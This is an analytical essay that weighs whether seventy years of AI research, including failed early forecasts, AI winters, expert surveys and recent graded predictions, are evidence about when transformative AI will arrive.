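# Seventy years of AI research as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive

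## The question and the three arguments drawn from the record

Artificial intelligence became a field of research at a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Since then, one of its central aims has been to build a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, and by most accounts nobody has succeeded. People who doubt that such a machine will arrive soon often ask why anyone should expect success in the next ten or twenty years after seventy years of failed attempts. The question is fair, but it combines several arguments that people rarely separate.

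John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in his 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop (*How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name*, Nautilus, 2026). The proposal rested on the conjecture that researchers can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2016 traced many old predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Disappointment followed, and funding and interest fell in the first "AI winter". After that, few experts treated human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, though mostly for "expert systems", commercial programs that did one narrow job. Much of the investment came later. Muehlhauser cites an estimate by the Berkeley computer scientist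 Stuart Russell that industry had probably invested more in AI in the five years or so before the estimate than governments had since the field began.

By late 2026 AI systems do a good part of the research on their own successors. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by the Berkeley nonprofit METR of the internal work of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Human researchers still run the process. An Anthropic co-founder,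 whose post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. In November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and two organisations that specialise in computer-checked proofs certified it within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

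### What has not arrived

People disagree about whether the seventy years of failure are over. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker NVIDIA, declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said he personally thought so too. Australian specialists quickly disagreed in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test. The disagreement can't be settled without a definition, so this section defines three terms.

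Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The definition depends only on the AI's effects, not on how it works or how general it is.

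Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, also written for Open Philanthropy, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one or more programs that can match any human at virtually every cognitive task, at no more than the cost of paying the human to do it.

The largest surveys of AI researchers define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for a system that performs no worse than a typical person in most professions, which is a weaker standard. Muehlhauser tried to make that weaker version testable. His definition requires a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. A machine near that cost limit would meet the definition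 but replace almost no workers. Below, HLMI has the stricter meaning used in the largest surveys.

A program that could do every kind of desk work as well as people, at the same cost, but could not control a robot body would be AGI on Davidson's definition. It would not be HLMI, because it could not rewire a house or lift a patient out of bed. Whether it was transformative would depend on how its owner used it. Davidson thinks AGI would probably transform work and society, but if a company used the program only internally, AGI would exist while the economy stayed much the same. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing, being deployed, and transforming society. They note that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, though they expect software to spread faster than electric motors did.

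AI could also be transformative without being general. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, count AI as transformative if it replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. A large collection of narrow programs could do that.

Forecasters often misunderstand one another for this reason. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below one half. Both forecasts are about a system that can take over AI research, even if it can do nothing else, so a sceptic who says that machines will not replace nurses by 2027 does not contradict either of them.

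"Far off" is also a different claim from "never". The Dartmouth conjecture had no date attached, so one can accept it and still expect the work to take three hundred years. Believing that it will never happen seems to be a minority position in the field. Of the 164 people who completed Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey at three AI conferences in 2018, 15 gave at least one answer that amounted to "never", which the researchers defined as more than 5,000 years away. All 15 gave that answer for systems that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for, but only five of them gave it for narrow systems that could do half of those tasks. Someone who holds that AGI is impossible needs a premise about minds or machines, because seventy years without success are consistent with impossibility but also with a project that takes eighty years. The arguments that follow are about when transformative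 AI will arrive.

### The arguments, premise by premise

The argument from failed predictions concerns the people who make forecasts:

1. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have repeatedly predicted human-level machines by some date, and the dates have passed without them.
2. Today's predictions of an early arrival resemble the old ones in who makes them and how.
3. If predictions of a certain kind have repeatedly failed, a new one of that kind deserves little weight.

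Therefore, today's predictions of an early arrival deserve little weight.

A sceptic would apply this argument to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he told an industry conference he expected progress to speed up again in 2027. The sceptic would discount this forecast because Altman sells AI and because founders of the field were confident too. Discounting it removes a reason to expect AGI soon, but doesn't provide a reason to expect it late.

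The argument from lack of success ignores what anybody predicted:

1. Human-level AI has been a central aim of an organised research field since 1956.
2. The field has not achieved it.
3. The longer a serious effort goes without success, the less likely it is to succeed in any given stretch of years ahead.

Therefore, success in the next couple of decades is unlikely.

Each year of failure may well lower the probability that transformative AI will arrive soon, but the conclusion holds only if the probability ends up low, and that depends on where it started and how fast it falls. Several formulas, of which Laplace's rule is the best known, turn a count of failures into a probability for the next attempt. Davidson built his framework partly to measure the drop, and found that the failures up to 2020 are evidence against high estimates for the following sixteen years but are not enough to justify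 very low ones.

The argument from experience appeals to people who have watched the field from inside:

1. People who have worked in AI for decades know best how far it has come and how far it has to go.
2. Most of them judge that human-level AI is far off.
3. On how long a job will take, the judgement of those who know it best is the best guide available.

Therefore, human-level AI is probably far off.

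Its second premise is a factual claim about what veterans think, which only a survey can establish. The third premise is more doubtful than it sounds, because knowing a field and forecasting its future are different skills. Muehlhauser cites research on expert performance suggesting that experts would probably be poor at forecasting HLMI in particular.

These arguments can fail separately, so a critic who refutes one has not yet answered the sceptic. If the early researchers had never made a public prediction, there would be no argument from failed predictions, but the seventy years would be just as long and the veterans might be just as doubtful. If nearly all the effort that counts took place in the last fifteen years, the figure of seventy years would greatly overstate how much people have tried. The argument from lack of success would then be much weaker, but the old predictions would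 still be wrong. If long experience turned out to be useless for forecasting, the argument from experience would fail, but the failures would remain.

The sceptic also cannot simply add the arguments together, because the argument from failed predictions treats AI researchers as bad forecasters, while the argument from experience relies on them being good ones. The sceptic could reply that if past errors were all towards dates that were too early, a researcher who says "far off" has corrected for a known bias. This reply was probably stronger a few years ago. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that almost everybody, himself included, had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the least accurate, and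 company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This finding weakens the reply but does not refute it, because eighteen months is a short period and progress over that period is not the arrival of AGI.

### When a record counts as evidence

Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only so far as it was more probable if the first is true than if the second is. Call AGI "near" if it arrives within twenty years from now, and "far off" if it arrives later or never. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record if AGI is far off, divided by the probability of the same record if AGI is near. Bayes' theorem then gives the update:

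odds of "far off" after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Before she looks at the history, Anna thinks "near" and "far off" equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. Then she considers the whole record of missed dates, lean years and veterans' doubts. She judges that a record like this had a 90% chance of occurring if AGI is far off and a 60% chance if it is near. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so her odds become 3 to 2 and her probability for "far off" rises from 50% to 60%. Ben starts from the same odds and accepts the same facts, but he thinks such a record would be very surprising if AGI were near, and gives it only a 10% chance in that case. His ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so his probability for "far off" rises to 90%.

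Anna and Ben disagree about one number, the probability of such a record if AGI is near, and listing the failures again will not help them settle it. There is some reason to think Ben's figure is too low. A technology that takes eighty years to develop will still be missing after seventy, and a 1965 forecast that AGI would arrive in 1985 is equally wrong whether AGI comes in 2040 or 2140.

On these definitions, the fact that AGI does not exist yet is not by itself evidence about whether it is near or far off. Both "near" and "far off" are measured from today, so both imply with certainty that nobody had built AGI before today, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The absence of AGI is evidence about timing only because it is evidence about how hard the problem is. If AGI were easy, someone would probably have built it by now, so its absence favours the view that it is hard, and a hard problem is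 more likely to need a long time from here. The strength of this argument from lack of success therefore depends on how much effort people put into building AGI during the seventy years.

The three arguments' likelihood ratios can be multiplied, so that three ratios of 2 make 8, only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. These are not. Muehlhauser found that many experts grew cautious after about 1973 because the earlier optimism had failed. Some of the veterans' doubt therefore comes from the failed predictions, and a sceptic who counts both in full counts some of the evidence twice.

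### Outside view, inside view and reference class

One way for Anna and Ben to arrive at their percentages is to take the inside view, which means studying the case itself: how much computation AGI would take to train and when somebody could afford it, which problems remain, and how today's systems compare with the goal. Muehlhauser used a rough version of this method in 2016, when he listed abilities that AI systems then lacked and confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. By most accounts he was right. The method's weakness is that the forecaster may have the wrong list of steps to AGI.

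Taking the outside view means setting aside the details of an undertaking and looking at how similar ones went. Davidson takes the term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and slightly extends it. He imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began and has since received one message a year, giving the number of researchers, the amount of computation and the news that AGI does not exist yet. He asks what probability that person should give to AGI by some later date, and treats the answer as a starting point that inside-view evidence can then raise or lower.

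An estimate based on how similar undertakings went depends heavily on which undertakings are chosen, a set called the reference class. Davidson used four such classes. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, a class which in his judgement supports a probability of at least 1% for AGI by 2036. He gave some weight to developments that transformed work and society, of which he counts two in ten thousand years, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. From these he drew a ceiling of 9% for the same date. Both figures come before he allows for the rapid growth of AI research, which raises them. The other two classes were exciting technologies now under development and notable mathematical conjectures, and he trusted the conjectures least. The Riemann hypothesis, a notable conjecture, had gone 167 years without a proof when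 Alpöge released his. Davidson's reviewers proposed further classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, cheap gold from lead and a flight to the moon, the last of which has since been achieved.

The arguments from failed predictions and from lack of success are both outside-view arguments. The first uses earlier AI forecasts as its reference class, and the second uses long efforts that have not yet succeeded. The argument from experience combines the inside and outside views. The veterans have an inside view built from decades of detail, but a layman who defers to them has not seen that detail and can only check how often people in their position have been right.

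## Past predictions of human-level AI, and whether their failure discredits new ones

People who doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon usually quote the same few predictions, nearly all from the field's first fifteen years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, looked up the originals. Several were milder in context, and a journalist probably invented at least one.

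### What the early researchers predicted

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years computers would achieve two narrower feats, winning the world chess championship and writing music that critics took seriously. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

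Simon's best-known forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Lists such as *Timeline of AI timelines* date it to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. In the same passage, Simon explained that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as flexible work in rough surroundings and some kinds of problem-solving and service. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI. That defends the forecast only in part, because nobody in 1980 had anything like machines that could do every job, even at great expense. Such machines would still not be HLMI, which must be cheaper than people at everything.

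I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, publicly revised his predictions. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would arrive before the end of the century. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. His estimate of the wait had grown from twenty years to twenty-four since 1959, though he was now predicting a more powerful machine.

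Marvin Minsky of MIT made vaguer predictions. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. That forecast failed on any ordinary meaning of "generation".

The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still called the quotation made up. There is good reason to believe him. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelt the name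 of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

John McCarthy's record is harder to judge. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". A range that wide is almost impossible to get wrong. Muehlhauser found no such forecast from McCarthy before 1977, so he seems to have learned this caution from the failures rather than shown it from the start.

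Other prominent people were cautious early on. Claude Shannon, who created information theory and took part in the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, one in which no single component had an easily described function. Two years later he wrote that the day when machines might get smarter than people was "a long way in the future". John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue for optimism at the 1961 discussion and asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. Most early AI papers did not mention timing, and the people who published dates may have been unusually hopeful.

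The only survey from this period supports that suspicion. In 1972, near the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of the hype, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. Of these, 27% said twenty years or less, 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty (percentages are rounded). Fifty years from 1972 was 2022, so by most accounts the largest group was right. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

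### Why the early methods stalled

Machine translation ran into trouble first. In 1966 an advisory committee told the American government that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. The government then cancelled all its funding for the work. Three years before the report, Shannon had explained that the programs worked mainly on grammar, while a first-rate translation needs at least some primitive notion of what the sentence means. For example, a program that only looks up words and rearranges them has no way to determine whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river.

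In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what simple neural networks cannot do. These networks consist of units that multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, and switch on if the total exceeds a threshold. The standard example is that no single unit can switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*. The unit must switch on for either input alone, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so 0 ≤ *t*, and when both are on, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*. But the first two conditions imply that *a* + *b* > 2*t*, and 2*t* is at least *t* because *t* is not negative, so no choice of weights works.

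Networks with more than one layer of units can do this task, but researchers at the time did not know how to train them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the first neural networks, wrote in 1962 about correcting a network by passing errors backwards through it, but did not know how to implement the idea. Funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing.

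Programs that solved problems by searching through possible moves suffered from combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. If there are ten options at each step, a three-step puzzle has a thousand possible solutions and a twenty-step puzzle has 10²⁰. A computer checking a billion per second would need about three thousand years to try them all. A program with no mistakes in its code could therefore work on a demonstration problem and be useless on a real one. The computer designer Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found the field growing very quickly. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, researchers had found that their methods did not work on larger problems.

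In 1973 James Lighthill delivered a critical report on AI to the British government, which then stopped funding AI research at all but two universities. The American military's research agency cut its AI funding at about the same time. Many histories date the first AI winter from 1973. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. In his account, it was basic research that suffered.

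The applications were mostly expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But an expert system cannot handle problems that its rules don't cover. Minsky and his fellow researcher Roger Schank complained in 1984 that the new products used programming techniques about twenty years old, which had become practical only because computers were cheaper.

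Muehlhauser thinks it is mostly a mistake to count the 1980s as a second broken promise of human-level AI, as sceptics often do. In the main collection of dated forecasts, he found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, to warn colleagues against inflated expectations.

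### Whether today's forecasters resemble the old ones

As long as AGI does not exist, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed is wrong, however good the forecaster was. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AGI would arrive in 2040 may turn out to be right, but nobody can know that yet. The argument from failed predictions therefore relies on a track record in which a 100% failure rate, among arrival dates that have passed, was guaranteed. The only forecasters who can already have been right are those who said "not yet", such as the 42% in 1972.

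The failures are also not independent of each other. Simon, Good and Minsky all predicted the same event, so when it didn't happen, they were all wrong together. The early researchers also shared assumptions. Many of them believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence, and when that belief proved false, every forecast that rested on it failed.

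Forecasters today may be making the same kinds of mistake. The evidence sceptics cite most is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. It concluded that experts contradict one another considerably, and that their predictions look just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

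Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of expert and non-expert predictions was wrong because of an error in constructing and reading a spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The main clue was that their public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts, according to *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* by AI Impacts, Grace's group. AI Impacts later revised the dataset, keeping 65 of the 95 predictions. The median predicted date stayed at 2030 and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046, but the group did not rerun the original analysis, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The correction removes one piece of evidence that experts forecast no better than anyone else, but it does not show that they forecast well. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014),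 in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had already judged experts to be poor at predicting dates, and generally overconfident, after case studies that included the Dartmouth proposal.

Another well-known complaint is that AI is "always twenty years away". If forecasters always said twenty years, the forecast would carry no information, since they would make it however far off AI was. Somebody who predicted in 2000 that AI would arrive in 2020, and in 2010 that it would arrive in 2030, has not learned anything about the date. A well-informed forecaster would keep naming roughly the same year, so the predicted wait would shrink by about a year every year.

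Grace was not persuaded by the complaint, and Muehlhauser was not persuaded by its literal version, but he proposed a weaker one. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may default to somewhere between 10 and 50 years, because less seems too soon without a clear path to the goal and more seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. From a chart of forecasts up to 2016, he estimated by eye that the median date had receded by about one year per calendar year, as the complaint implies. That pattern has since broken. According to Sarma and colleagues, expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. The newer forecasts may be wrong, but forecasters are not just repeating the same number of years.

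Critics also say that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths, so that they will live to see it. Grace did not find this convincing, and it is hard to test. Most working adults can expect to live another twenty or thirty years, so a forecast of that length usually falls within the forecaster's lifetime even when it is made for good technical reasons. The 1972 survey counts against the claim, since 42% chose more than fifty years, and few of them can have expected to live that long.

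All these patterns depend on whose predictions the collectors found. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which one of those futurists had co-founded, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that the institute had created. Collectors from a different social circle might have found different forecasts. Grace worried that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that forecasts of early arrival are more likely to be published. If she is right, published forecasts are biased towards early dates in every period, including this one, and the sceptic's second premise is partly true.

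In 2016, Muehlhauser complained that hardly any forecasters explained their reasoning in enough detail for others to identify which number was wrong. Unlike most earlier forecasters, some now publish figures that others can check within a year or two.

### The first-step fallacy

The most substantial early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. Muehlhauser concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected a weak attack from an outsider who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger. AI researchers barely replied at the time, and often misrepresented Dreyfus when they did. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had looked into AI at the time, fifteen hours of talking mainly to optimists might have made him share their enthusiasm, but forty hours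 of serious study, particularly after 1965, would probably have brought him closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

Critics such as Dreyfus describe a "first-step fallacy", in which people get a simple system to work and assume they are on the way to a machine with real, usable intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing a taller tree would bring the monkey closer to the moon, but it could never get there by climbing trees.

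The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People who hold it describe each success at a particular task, such as chess or translation, as a step towards general AI. Mitchell argues that the obstacle to general AI is common sense, and that success at a narrow task does not show that this obstacle has been overcome.

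Today's systems improve as developers use more computation and data, so the fallacy may no longer apply. The optimists of the 1960s had solved a few small problems but had no evidence about larger ones, and when they tried those, the computation required exploded. People can now check whether larger models solve harder problems, and so far they often have. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. It would be a mistake to dismiss a long run of such results as one lucky first step.

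Rising benchmark scores still do not show what real work AI will be able to do. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, which measures how well AI can do AI research. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code, so a high score does not show that AI can do the job. This is a bigger problem for forecasts of HLMI than for forecasts of automated AI research, which extrapolate from software tasks to other software tasks. HLMI includes nursing and plumbing, so forecasting it from the same scores means assuming that progress will carry over to physical work the tests do not measure. That is much closer to the inference Dreyfus and Mitchell reject.

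### Recent predictions that people have graded

Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics for fifty years, has kept the longest public scorecard of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and he has graded them every year since. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He had predicted that before 2025 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door, and none had by 2026. He had also expected companies to be selling conversational assistants with good long-term memory by 2025, and he counts that as a miss because he thinks current ones still lack it. His closest equivalent to human-level AI is a robot that understands its own existence and that of humans as well as a six-year-old does, which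 he does not expect before 2050.

In mid-2026, Brooks graded seven more of his predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some of them before their dates had arrived. For example, he is already confident that nobody will deploy a robot by 2028 that can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. Nineteen predictions remain open.

Brooks's record deserves respect, but a high score is easier to get than it looks. Most of his predictions say "no earlier than" some year, and they come true if the thing never happens. A person who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every technology would have a perfect score today. Brooks also grades his own predictions, and at least one grade is generous. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that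 thing, though by his own description they are built on deep networks. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's speed and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. By February 2026 the overall pace was about 0.65. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

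The average covers very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' model predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. AI Futures Project explained to a reader that this was because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

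Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions by category, which gave a pace of 65%. A simple average of all fifteen individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The two forecasters then used the 65% figure to correct the forecast. At that pace, the progress expected in the roughly 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, until the end of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the dates for the whole transition from automated coding to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Some of the shortfall has since closed. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation was about on track. By November 2026, the group again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

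The scenario was never a forecast that everything would happen on those dates. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the authors knowingly accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for concrete detail. Kokotajlo already had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that his 2021 forecast of the following five years was nearly all correct, though the blog's author helped write the scenario. Two of the events it lists as misses, American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, happened earlier than he had predicted.

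Other optimists did badly. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was mostly false, according to the review *2025 in AI predictions*. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of that year his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could. The company did not achieve this. Like the forecasts of the 1960s, these came from enthusiasts and did not include steps that anybody could check along the way.

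In 2015, as a journalist, Dylan Matthews criticised the effective altruism movement for its preoccupation with AI. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) he says he takes the community's predictions much more seriously because many of them came true, though he works for a funder that belongs to it. He also mentions the Extropians, futurists of the 1990s, as a case that went badly. They overlap with the mailing-list circle that supplied 18 of the 65 collected forecasts, so even a judgement about one community's record depends on which decade and which members one counts.

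Neither scorecard is enough to determine when transformative AI will arrive. Brooks's correct predictions are mostly about robots, and those in *AI 2027* are mostly about software and money, so both records could stay good for years. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

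### What a missed date shows

A failed forecast is mainly evidence about the forecaster's reliability. Suppose Anna again thinks "near" and "far off" equally likely, and a researcher tells her that AGI is near. She assumes he would say this with 80% probability if it were near and 20% if it were far off. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so her probability for "near" rises from 50% to 80%. Then she learns that he has said the same thing every year since 1985. She now thinks he would say it with 95% probability in either case, so the ratio is 1 and her probability returns to 50%. It should fall below 50% only if she believes he is more likely to say "near" when AGI is far off than when it is near.

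Bold predictions of human-level AI could be a bad sign if researchers promise most when their work is going worst. Patrick Winston, who worked on AI at MIT, recalled in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves locked into ever greater exaggeration. But that explanation fits a field short of money, and AI companies in 2026 are well funded.

The size of the miss and the forecaster's confidence matter too. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. None did. A forecaster whose 60% forecasts are perfectly calibrated is wrong four times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgment and even weaker evidence about how far off such a result was. In November 2026, Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann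 hypothesis, with Claude's help. McLau's prediction still failed, because the proof involved a different company's model and a mathematician took part, but anyone who had concluded from his miss that such a result was decades away would have made a much bigger mistake.

A missed date can still be evidence that AGI is further off if the forecast rested on a specific claim about the problem that turned out to be false. Early researchers thought that great chess playing would reveal the principles of all intelligence. Chess took four decades instead of one, and the champion program could do almost nothing else, which showed that general intelligence was harder to build than they had believed. That difficulty also supports the argument from lack of success, so a sceptic who has already counted the decades without AGI should not also give the failed forecasts full weight.

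## Whether seventy years of research contain no breakthrough

Sceptics often strengthen the argument from lack of success by claiming that seventy years of research have produced no breakthrough. If true, this would be evidence beyond the number of years alone, because a field that has found nothing new is in a worse position than one that has made partial progress. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a breakthrough.

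### Four meanings of "breakthrough"

People use the word for a new scientific idea, for a sudden jump in measured ability, for an economic transformation, and for AGI itself.

If "breakthrough" means AGI, then anyone who agrees that the field has not reached AGI must also agree that seventy years of research contain no breakthrough. But the two claims are then the same, so a sceptic who has already counted the years without AGI as evidence cannot count the lack of a breakthrough as further evidence.

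Under the other three meanings, the premise is a factual claim that could be false. It is probably true if a breakthrough means economic transformation, since no AI system has yet changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. But economic transformation comes later than the technical breakthroughs behind it. Electrical engineering had already produced breakthroughs by 1900, although electricity had not yet transformed the economy.

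The record does contain new ideas and sudden jumps, and they often came separately.

### From backpropagation to reasoning models

Backpropagation solved the problem of training a neural network with more than one layer of units. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributes to the error. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6, and the right answer is 5. If the error is half the squared difference, the chain rule of calculus shows that it rises at a rate of (6 − 5) × 3 = 3 with the first weight and (6 − 5) × 2 = 2 with the second. Lowering each weight by a hundredth of its rate gives weights of 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to 5.87.

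Both sums contain the factor (6 − 5), and reusing such factors saves computation. One backward pass gives the rates for every weight, even if there are billions, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made its use in neural networks widely known in 1986. Backpropagation was clearly a new idea, but for the next 25 years it led to useful systems, such as programs that read handwritten digits, without producing a dramatic jump.

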